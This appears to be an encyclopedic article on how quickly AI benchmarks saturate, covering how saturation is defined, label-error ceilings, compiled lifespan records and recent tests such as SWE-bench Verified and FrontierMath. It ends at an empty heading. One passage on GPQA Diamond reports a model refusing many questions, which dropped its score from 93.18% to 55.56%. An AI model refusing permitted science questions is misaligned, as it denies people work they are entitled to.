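# The shrinking time from AI benchmark release to saturation

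## What benchmarks are and when they count as saturated

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Computer buyers used the word earlier for a program they ran on several machines to decide which to purchase. In AI the practice grew from the mid-1980s, when the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek promoted what he called the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critical history of the practice, adds to the definition that a community of researchers must also adopt the data and scoring rule as a shared way to compare methods.

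Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems all score close to the maximum, because the test no longer shows which of them is better. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, stayed in use for a decade or more, but many tests released since 2018 lasted a few years or only months. Measuring how much benchmark lifespans have shortened requires deciding when each one begins and ends, and neither date is obvious.

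### Scores, baselines and ceilings

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) illustrates the parts of a benchmark well. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid online workers to write questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles and to mark the answers in the text. One passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity". The full dataset has 107,785 such pairs. The researchers used 80% of the articles for training, 10% for development and 10% for the test set, which produces the official score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, includes separation from the training data in its definition of a test set. When test items or close copies of them get into the training data, researchers call it contamination.

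A metric turns a system's answers into a number. SQuAD uses two. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "gravity" and a system answers "under gravity", it scores 0 on exact match. Half of its words are correct and it includes every word of the reference, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. The F1 score for the whole test is the average over all questions. A leaderboard is a public table of such scores, and the top entry is the best score to date, or "state of the art".

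When SQuAD came out, its starting score, the best that any system had at release, was 51.0% F1. The benchmark's makers got this score with a fairly simple statistical model. Random guessing scored 4.3% and people scored 86.8%, so the headroom up to the human baseline was 35.8 points.

Both of those reference points are less reliable than they look. To get the human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. People often disagreed only about inessential words, which is why the human exact-match score was only 77.0%. A human baseline is the score of a particular group under particular conditions, and researchers dispute several of the well-known ones. The starting score depends on which methods people have tried by the release date. Within about four months, another team had reached 70.3% F1 with a neural network.

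Headroom can also be measured up to the ceiling, the highest score a system could realistically attain. The ceiling is often below 100% because some reference answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets, then showed each flagged item they checked to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. By this rule, 15 of MNIST's 10,000 test images are mislabeled (0.15%), as are 2,916 of the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use as a test set (5.8%).

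Because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a system that labelled every picture correctly might score only about 94%. The best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). With a ceiling of 94%, that leaves roughly three points to gain instead of nine. The problem can be worse on tests that are hard by design. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, on one difficult image benchmark, 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors were on images flagged as mislabeled.

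SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is a recent example outside vision. In each problem, a model must repair a fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct repairs. Those flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark and would limit a system with no inside knowledge to a score of about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

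Such ceilings are estimates, and a system can exceed them for reasons other than skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more than smaller models do, which raises their standard scores.

### Three end points

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no agreed rule for when a benchmark is saturated. Three rules are in use.

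Under the simplest rule, a benchmark is saturated on the date the best system passes the human baseline. By this rule GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks released in April 2018, lasted about sixteen months. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best system in May 2019 scored 83.8 points, against 87.1 for humans. By August, VentureBeat's *AI researchers launch SuperGLUE, a rigorous benchmark for language understanding* listed several models above the human average.

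Under another rule, a benchmark is saturated when scores come near the ceiling. Applying this rule requires estimating the ceiling and deciding what "near" means, and people often do both by eye.

Under the strictest of the three definitions, a benchmark is saturated when the best systems can no longer be told apart statistically. A test contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so every score depends partly on luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ right-or-wrong questions as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. This is 0.7 percentage points for a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions, and close to 3 points for a score in the mid-eighties on 164 questions. The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, and a gap smaller than about twice that could easily be due to chance.

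The threshold also depends on how the scores are analysed. Comparing two models question by question usually reduces the noise, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Questions that share a passage, as in SQuAD, can increase it. On one reading test, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. Leaderboards mostly don't account for these effects. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

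The three dates can fall far apart, as an invented example shows. The test has 1,000 questions, and people score 80% on it. Fifty of its reference answers are wrong, so the ceiling is 95%, and a score within five points of that counts as "near the ceiling". The last column gives the largest gap between the best and fifth-best systems that chance would plausibly produce, calculated with Miller's formula at the 95% confidence level.

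| Months after release | Best score | Fifth-best score | Gap (points) | Gap that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 31% | 9 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 82% | 73% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 91% | 86% | 5 | 2.8 |
| 42 | 93% | 92% | 1 | 2.3 |

The best system has passed the human baseline by month 18. It nears the ceiling at month 30, when the test still clearly separates it from the fifth-best system. By month 42, the gap between the two is indistinguishable from noise. The test has therefore lasted a year and a half, two and a half years or three and a half years, depending on which of these counts as saturation. If it had 200 questions instead of 1,000, chance could produce a gap of about 6 points at month 30, and the same top five systems would already be indistinguishable then rather than at month 42.

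The stretch between month 18 and month 42 is common because a benchmark can still separate models that score above the human baseline. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Two models scoring 75% and 90% would both be past the experts but still 15 points apart, a gap too large to explain by chance. The top three scores on that leaderboard are now 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%. The first and third differ by two questions, and chance alone could produce a gap of about eight. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models for this reason, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

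On some tests, scores can keep rising past human performance. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of optimization problems, such as making a numerical program run faster, where a system can go well beyond the reference speed that human programmers set.

### Stagnation

The statistical rule can also wrongly count a test as saturated when it is too hard for every system. All the scores then cluster near the bottom, so no one can tell the systems apart on the day of release, even though nobody would call the test solved.

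GLUE contained a similar case. One of its nine tasks, built on the Winograd schemas, tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. In May 2019, the best overall GLUE score was only 3.3 points below the human score, but the top result on this task was 65.1%, the same as a program would get by always giving the most common answer. People scored 95.9%.

Akhtar and colleagues call this condition stagnation. They call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. This is the most useful of the available definitions because stagnation can end. A new kind of model may spread the scores out again, whereas a test at its ceiling has no room for higher scores. The definition is hard to apply because good estimates of the ceiling are rare. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in,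 so their numerical index of saturation can be high even for a test on which every model does badly.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) lists three possible causes of a flat score curve: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the test, or scores have reached the ceiling. Only the last is saturation, but all three look much the same on a leaderboard. A plateau can also be temporary. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of best scores by shape, and 241 most resembled a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

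### From release to saturation

The release-to-saturation interval is the time from a benchmark's publication until it meets a stated definition of saturation. The publication date also needs a definition, because a benchmark's paper, dataset and public leaderboard can appear months apart.

SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, has more than one possible release date. The paper came out in May 2019, with a trial version of the site planned for the same month and a final version for July. VentureBeat's report of the official launch described the leaderboard as still to come, and ETCentric's *SuperGLUE Is Benchmark For Language-Understanding AI* (2019), dated 22 August, placed that launch in the previous week. By then, the benchmark had grown from seven tasks to eight. The three months between paper and launch would be a quarter of the life of a benchmark that lasted one year, though they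 would hardly matter over ten.

Revised versions make the time to saturation depend even more on which release date is used. The original SWE-bench dates from 2023, and OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of its problems, in August 2024. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had stopped using Verified, eighteen months after that version's release and more than two years after the original's.

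Although these measurements are imprecise, the intervals do seem to have become shorter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* makes the strong claim that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now "saturated in months". The cause is still an open question, with four main explanations. General-purpose models may be improving faster than the specialised systems before them. Test design may have changed, including how high starting scores are and how much headroom they leave. Developers may be aiming more effort at each test. Part of the trend may also come from how it is measured, since the average depends on the choice of tests, end points and observation periods.

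These explanations can all be true at once. A new test might start with little room for improvement, attract heavy investment from its first week and be taken by a model that is better at everything, while a small question set makes scores reach the statistical end point sooner. Each of these factors would shorten the recorded interval, so its length alone is not enough to determine how much of the shortening reflects faster progress in AI.

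## What the compiled records of saturation times show

A handful of compilations provide the evidence that benchmarks don't last as long as they used to. The compilations cover different tests and use different end points, so their figures can't simply be pooled.

### The Dynabench chart

The best-known record is a chart of six benchmarks that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues published in *Dynabench* (2021) to argue for a new testing platform. They wrote that models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance and now routinely do so within a few years. The six benchmarks are MNIST, ImageNet, SQuAD, GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 (a later version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer) and Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations for testing speech recognition.

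The tests use different metrics, so the chart puts all scores on one scale:

$$\text{scaled score} = \frac{X - \text{human}}{|\text{start} - \text{human}|}$$

Here $X$ is a system's score, "human" is the human baseline, and "start" is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every curve begins at −1 and crosses zero when a system passes the human baseline. For example, the early neural network's score of 70.3 on SQuAD becomes (70.3 − 86.8) / |51.0 − 86.8|, or −0.46, which is a little over half the way from the starting result to the human baseline.

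The scale makes the crossing point easy to see, but it also affects how steep a curve looks. A ten-point gain covers a quarter of the distance to the crossing point if scores start 40 points below it, and the whole distance if they start ten points below. A steep curve can therefore mean fast improvement, a small starting gap or both.

The chart plots curves without stating durations, and the figures people give for them differ somewhat. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), which announced the platform, gives figures for three of the tests. *Dynatask* (2022), a follow-up paper, gives rougher figures for six. Two essays that reprint the chart, *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* and NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, give different figures for the same curves.

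| Benchmark | Published | Stated time to saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | More than 15 years (*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*); more than 20 (NLP News) |
| MNIST | 1998 | About 18 years (Meta AI); more than 15 (*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*); more than 20 (NLP News) |
| ImageNet | 2009 | About 6 years (Meta AI) |
| SQuAD | 2016 | About a year (*Dynatask*) |
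| GLUE | 2018 | About a year (Meta AI and *Dynatask*) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | About a year (*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*); one to two years (NLP News) |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | About a year (*Dynatask*) |

The shorter figures are approximate too. GLUE's "about a year" was nearer sixteen months. The main contrast still holds, since 18 years is far longer than one or two on any reading of the curves. But the figures are too coarse to rank the recent tests against each other or to show whether lifespans kept falling after 2016.

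A bigger problem is that the old tests and the new ones measure different things. MNIST and ImageNet consist of images and Switchboard of speech, while every test in the table from 2016 onwards is about written language. The chart therefore can't separate a general shortening of saturation times from a difference between fields. The GLUE paper described solving the benchmark as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", which reuse what a model learned on one task for another. GLUE was still saturated quickly, but the paper's expectation makes it unlikely that the test was designed to be easy.

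Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), published by the company Contextual AI, adding six language-model tests: SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. They wrote that SuperGLUE had saturated even faster than GLUE, but that the curves for later tests were slightly less steep. They attributed this partly to researchers building much harder tests in response to the quick saturation of earlier ones. Researchers had also begun to test models with few or no worked examples, whereas earlier systems had usually trained on thousands of examples from the benchmark itself.

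That remark fits poorly with how the chart has been used. Its makers say scientists and publications used the 2021 version as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating. The 2023 version does show a large difference between the oldest tests and the rest, but there is no sign of a continuing fall among the tests released since GLUE, and if anything the intervals got a little longer. HellaSwag was "basically solved" by 2023, and BIG-Bench Hard was the only new test on which models remained well short of people.

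Many readers know the chart from Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which republishes the 2023 data on a scale from −100 to 0. This version labels the twelve benchmarks by capability, so SQuAD becomes "reading comprehension", MMLU becomes "general knowledge tests" and HellaSwag becomes "predictive reasoning". The new labels are easier to understand, but they suggest much broader abilities than the data support. Passing the human score on SQuAD means finding short answers in Wikipedia passages as well as a group of online workers did, and Kiela and colleagues stressed that such models were far from human-like language ability.

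The republished data cover 1998 to 2023. Switchboard dates from 1992, so its curve must be missing at least the first six years, which may be one reason the two essays differ on how long the benchmark lasted.

In an endnote to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), Max Roser agreed that the chart shows faster development but warned against overstating it, because the intervals partly depend on when researchers began comparing machines with people. If someone had built a test like GLUE in the 1990s, its curve would have risen slowly for two decades before climbing sharply at the end, and the chart would show language understanding as one of the slow cases.

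### The Papers With Code study

Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, far more than a chart of a dozen famous tests covers. They took record scores from 2008 to mid-2021 from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers.

The typical benchmark doesn't saturate, because hardly anyone uses it. Only 1,935 of these benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. Among the language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined.

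To study the shape of progress, Ott and colleagues kept only curves with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since a benchmark with several metrics has several curves. They then sorted the curves by shape using a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that groups similar items.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
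| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The 378 curves with an early rise are the closest thing in the study to a count of quickly saturated tests, but they aren't quite that. A curve belongs in this group if it soon came close to the best result on record, whatever that result was. The group can therefore include tests on which progress merely stalled. Ott and colleagues had no human scores or estimated ceilings for most of the tests, and they chose to measure each improvement against the benchmark's own history:

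$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

$R_i$ is the new record, $R_{i-1}$ the previous one, $A$ the first reported result and $M$ the best. If a test's records were 40%, 55% and 60%, the first improvement would count as 0.75 of all progress and the second as 0.25, even though the best score was still 40 points short of 100%. This formula measures how far the field has come towards its own best result so far, while Kiela's measures how far a system is from human performance.

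The one-year requirement for including curves excludes tests whose record scores all came within a few months, so the sorting leaves out some of the fastest cases. It also leaves out tests that attracted too few attempts.

Ott and colleagues conclude that a significant share of benchmarks quickly head towards stagnation or saturation, and that the effect was "especially marked in the recent past". The history of the language tests fits this description. Researchers created many new ones between 2015 and 2018, large gains clustered around 2018 and 2019, and from 2019 on there were no new records on many tests. Computer vision fits the description less closely. Benchmarking in image classification increased sharply around 2013, and researchers were still setting new records well into 2021.

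The study documents that many tests flattened early, but it doesn't estimate lifespan by year of release, for example by comparing tests from 2012 with tests from 2018. Someone could attempt this with the same data, but gaps in Papers With Code would make the results less reliable. From a sample of 20 datasets and 365 papers citing them, Ott and colleagues estimated that the site held only about a third of all record-setting results. A missing record makes a test appear to reach a given score later than it did. Ott and colleagues also cite an analysis that found the site somewhat biased towards recent work. If its coverage of old tests is worse, scores on those tests will seem to have risen more slowly, and lifespans will seem to have shrunk more than they did.

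The Dynabench chart isn't an independent check on this source, because Papers With Code was also used to find results for the 2023 update.

### Lifespans in "Killed by LLM"

The most convenient source for actual durations is *Killed by LLM*, an informal list kept by the GitHub user R0bk of benchmarks that large language models, the text-trained systems behind modern chatbots, have beaten. A January 2025 notice from the UMBC Center for AI, *Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems*, describes the list as covering public benchmarks that such systems have largely solved since 2018.

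The table gives each test's age at saturation, according to the list as of early 2025. It leaves out the list's entry for the Turing test, which has no fixed set of questions.

| Released | Benchmark | What it tests | Age at saturation (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–17 | WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87 |
| | SQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 34 |
| | TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 25 |
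| 2018–19 | SWAG | Choosing what happens next | 5 |
| | GLUE | Nine language tasks | 13 |
| | SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD with unanswerable questions | 11 |
| | AI2 ARC | School science questions | 60 |
| | SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | 5 |
| | HellaSwag | A harder version of SWAG | 46 |
| | WinoGrande | A larger, harder set of pronoun problems | 44 |
| | ARC-AGI | Puzzles on coloured grids | 61 |
| 2020–21 | MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 |
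| | BIG-Bench | More than 200 varied tasks | 10 |
| | HumanEval | Short programming problems | 34 |
| | GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | 25 |
| | MATH | Competition maths problems | 42 |
| 2022–23 | BIG-Bench Hard | A difficult subset of BIG-Bench | 20 |
| | IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 4 |

If lifespans had been falling steadily, each release cohort (the tests published in the same span of years) should have a lower median lifespan than the one before.

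| Release cohort | Tests | Median (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–17 | 3 | 34 | 25–87 |
| 2018–19 | 8 | 28.5 | 5–61 |
| 2020–21 | 5 | 30 | 10–42 |
| 2022–23 | 2 | 12 | 4–20 |

The compiled records do not show a steady decline in time to saturation. The median stays at roughly two and a half years for tests released up to 2021, and the drop after that depends on two tests. The averages look more like a decline, at 49, 31, 28 and 12 months from the oldest cohort to the newest, but the first is high almost entirely because of WSC. Without it, the oldest cohort would average 29.5 months, about the same as the next two.

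This is a weak test, because a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed in a list of 18 entries. The 2018–19 median is especially sensitive to any single benchmark. Four of the benchmarks from those years were saturated within 13 months, and the other four lasted at least 44. Removing one of the quick ones would raise the median from 28.5 to 44 months, and removing one of the slow ones would lower it to 13.

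The split also helps explain why the Dynabench chart looks so dramatic. The original chart included GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 from 2018 and 2019, and models saturated both quickly. The four slow tests from the same two years were still unsaturated when the chart appeared in April 2021. On the chart, their curves would have been well short of the zero line or only partly drawn. The chart was accurate in showing that its own tests were saturated within a year, but about half of the comparable tests on R0bk's list lasted four to five times as long.

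The list omits two groups of tests, and both omissions should make lifespans appear to fall. It covers only tests that language models have solved since 2018, so a test from 2012 could be included only if it lasted at least five years. Tests from that time that were solved sooner are missing, which makes the oldest cohort's lifespans look longer than they were. Tests that no model had solved by early 2025 are also missing, which shortens the newest cohort's recorded lifespans most. The median lifespans of tests released before 2022 are flat anyway, so the omissions probably don't explain the lack of a steady decline.

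R0bk defines saturation loosely, with no numerical threshold. A benchmark counts as saturated when it can no longer measure the frontier, meaning it can no longer help answer a question like "Can AI do X?" Anyone can propose an entry by supplying the two dates, the original and final scores, the model that first reached saturation and some evidence. R0bk describes the project as "a bit of fun" and warns that scores and dates may contain errors.

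It also gives an example of how far sources can disagree. On MATH, the model Qwen-2.5-72B-instruct scored 83.1 in its developer's technical report, 79.0 in an evaluation by Stanford researchers and 38.7 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. R0bk prioritizes the developer's figure, which will tend to make saturation dates earlier when developers report higher scores than outside testers do, as in this case.

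Several entries would change under a different definition of release or saturation. SQuAD lasts 34 months here but "about a year" in *Dynatask*. GLUE's 13 months end when the best system still scored below the human score. The list treats ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as saturated, but Akhtar and colleagues, who judge saturation by whether a test can still separate the leading models, give both as examples of tests that have not saturated. BIG-Bench's ten months run from 2021, but Ott and colleagues date the benchmark to 2022, which would leave a few months at most.

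IFEval is the most doubtful entry. Its time to saturation, four months, is the shortest on the list, and it is one of only two tests in the newest cohort. If the real figure were sixteen months, the cohort's median would rise from 12 to 18 months. The list has too few tests released from 2022 onwards to support much of a conclusion about them, and later results are needed to settle the matter.

### Snapshots of tests in use

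Other compilations record how many tests are saturated at a given time, but not when each one became saturated. The most careful is the study by Akhtar and colleagues. They started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, added some widely cited tests, and narrowed the set to 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. These benchmarks were 1 to 114 months old.

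For each test they compared the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, and computed an index between 0 and 1:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

$SE_\Delta$ is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. When the gap is small compared with that error, the index is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues count values of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 tests met that threshold.

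That count depends heavily on the choice to calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. This was meant to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results, and it makes a test with 1,000 questions count as if it had about 32. If the best system on such a test scores 91% and the fifth-best 86%, a gap well beyond chance, the index is still 0.68, just under the threshold for high saturation. With all 1,000 questions in the formula, it would be practically zero.

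When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands, which run from very low to very high. Using the full number can only lower the index, so "nearly half" is best read as a high estimate of the share of benchmarks that are saturated. The comparison between more and less saturated benchmarks is more reliable.

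The results by age are more relevant to how long tests last. Of the tests released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The difference wasn't statistically significant. One reading is that tests often saturate within their first two years, and those that don't can last a long time. But the way tests were selected may also explain the pattern. Most were included because developers still reported them, and all needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Old tests that researchers had dropped after saturation would rarely qualify, so the old tests in the sample are probably unusually durable.

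A survey of reasoning tests, *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026), found a much stronger link with age. Of the benchmarks that remained unsolved, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. At least one family of models had solved nearly all tests released before 2025. The only unsolved benchmarks from before 2023 were ActivityNet and EgoSchema, which involve video as well as text.

In the survey, all the unsolved reasoning tests date from 2024 or later. This is a sign that tests are solved quickly, as the survey says, but it doesn't show that they are being solved faster than before. If every reasoning test in history had been solved exactly two years after its release, a survey in early 2026 would find the same thing. Detecting a change in lifespan would require the same survey from several different years.

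Stanford HAI's chart of eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025 is closer to a continuous record. It shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, a different scale from Kiela's. SQuAD's starting score would be 59% on this scale, compared with −1 on Kiela's, so a test with high initial scores looks nearly saturated from the start. Because the chart has only one point per year, it can't show whether a test lasted five months or eleven. The same chapter says that tests are now "saturated in months", but also that harder ones often stay useful for "only a few years". The annual data fit the second claim better, but only because they are too coarse to establish the first.

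Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. It gives this as its reason for combining many tests into one index, but doesn't support it with a list of durations. As a rough check, the median across all 18 tests in R0bk's list is 27.5 months, which is within Epoch's range. But only seven of the tests lasted between one and three years, while five saturated in less than a year and six took longer than three. The range therefore describes a typical language test reasonably well but is a poor guide to how long any particular one will last.

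## How quickly tests released since 2023 have saturated

R0bk's list has little on tests released after 2021. Seven prominent tests published between late 2023 and late 2025 help fill that gap.

Four of the seven tests consist of self-contained problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,700 expert-level questions from dozens of academic subjects. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. In ARC-AGI-2, a model is shown a few solved grid puzzles and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

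The other three tests involve practical work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model fixes bugs in real software. OSWorld has 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, such as handling files or moving information between applications. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the model's work on each project with a paid professional's.

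| Benchmark | Released | Starting score | Human score | Latest best score | Saturated? | End point used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 42% | 65% or 81% (experts) | 96.3% (2026) | Winter 2025, after about 24 months | Judgement of Epoch's Greg Burnham |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | About 12% | About 72% | 66.3% (early 2026) | Not by early 2026 | Human score |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | About 33% | – | 93.9% (2026) | Feb 2026, after 18 months | Top scores statistically tied and near the estimated ceiling |
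| FrontierMath | Nov 2024 | Under 2% | – | 87% (Tiers 1–3), 88% (Tier 4) (June 2026) | Borderline after 19 months | Top scores tied and near the ceiling |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 13.4% | – | 53% (June 2026) | Not by June 2026 | Near the ceiling |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | – | – | 84.6% (Feb 2026) | Not by Feb 2026 | Top scores tied and near the ceiling |
| Remote Labor Index | Oct 2025 | 2.5% | The professional's work is the standard | 41.3% (Nov 2026) | Not yet | Near the ceiling |

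A dash marks a figure not cited here. The OSWorld and ARC-AGI-2 scores are the oldest in the table, and newer models have probably beaten them.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has the best-documented history of the seven. In tests run by Epoch AI, GPT-4 Turbo scored 42% in the month the benchmark came out, and the record was still only 54% in June 2024. Then OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. By December 2024 the record was 77%. It reached 84% in March 2025 and 87% in July, and Stanford HAI gives 93% for the end of that year.

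In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues that GPQA did not really saturate until the winter of 2025. He finds it impressive that the test lasted two years, because its makers wrote it before today's reasoning models were on the horizon. Some supposedly hard mathematics tests saturated completely when o1 appeared, but GPQA did not. Burnham credits the effort that went into it. Several experts reviewed each question, and specialists tried questions from each other's fields, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists.

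His date is a judgement, and the human-baseline rule gives a shorter interval. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in late 2024, above the 81.2% that Stanford HAI uses as the expert score, which would make the interval about 13 months. But when Epoch tested the version of o3 released in April 2025, it scored only 82%. On Epoch's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to outscore the experts, in March 2025, after 16 months.

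Near the ceiling, a model's rank can depend on things that have little to do with science, such as how refusals are scored. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came second on GPQA Diamond with 93.18% when Vals AI had an older model answer the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

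### SWE-bench Verified and the meaning of "close to 100%"

The earliest Claude score for SWE-bench Verified in CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* is 33.4%, which is the starting score in the table. Later scores in the series, all from the developer's own tests, include 49.0%, 80.9% and 93.9%.

Stanford HAI's 2026 report seems to contradict itself about this test. It says in one passage that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but later in the same chapter it gives the best score as of February 2026 as about 76.8%, with other leading models in the low to mid 70s.

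The two passages use different scales. The later figures are raw scores, while the first passage describes Stanford HAI's chart of eleven benchmarks, on which 100% is the human score. A human score of 82% would turn raw scores of 49.0% and 80.9% into 60% and 99%, which is close to the rise in the report. The 82% is back-calculated, so it is only a rough estimate of the chart's baseline. On this reading, the best models had nearly caught up with people but still failed about a fifth of the 500 problems. Anyone who takes "close to 100%" as a raw score will think models had solved nearly all the problems a year before they did, if they have at all.

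The score also depends on the agent software, the program that lets a model open files, edit code and run it. The 76.8% comes from a leaderboard view limited to runs with the same agent software, but developers who report their own results can choose a setup that suits their model.

The uniform runs are the better basis for judging saturation. In February 2026 the best and fifth-best scores were 76.8% and 72.8%. With 500 problems, chance could produce a gap as large as about 5.4 points between two such scores, so the test could no longer reliably separate them. Both scores were also fairly close to the ceiling of about 84% implied by OpenAI's audit. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark that month, so eighteen months is a reasonable estimate of its useful life.

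The later score of 93.9% is about ten points above the supposed ceiling. The ceiling may have been too low, since OpenAI had audited only problems that one of its models found difficult. Or newer models may have learned the expected fixes from their training data, as OpenAI suspected of earlier models, in which case the extra points are weak evidence of skill.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the hardest of the seven to classify. Every model scored under 2% at its launch in November 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). The best result in Epoch's data was still only 25% in August 2025, from GPT-5. But Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once.

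Scores then rose quickly. At the end of 2025, the best model solved 31.3% of Tier 4, a group of exceptionally difficult problems that Epoch added to the original FrontierMath set. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of Tier 4 and 87% of Tiers 1–3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Some of that jump came from corrections to the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of the original problems, and on 12 June 2026 it released a corrected version with 338 problems, 12 fewer than before. Digital Applied reports that the corrections raised all models' scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged. The rise from 31% to 88% therefore reflects both better models and better answer keys, and there is no simple way to separate their effects.

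Whether FrontierMath has saturated depends partly on the tier. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, but that tier now has only 43 problems, so chance could produce a gap of about 16 points. Tiers 1–3 have 295 problems, enough to detect differences of roughly six points. Fable 5 left 13% of them unsolved, which is little room for improvement on a test where scores had more than tripled in under a year. In September 2026, Epoch announced a harder test made of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

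### Large gains on tests that remain open

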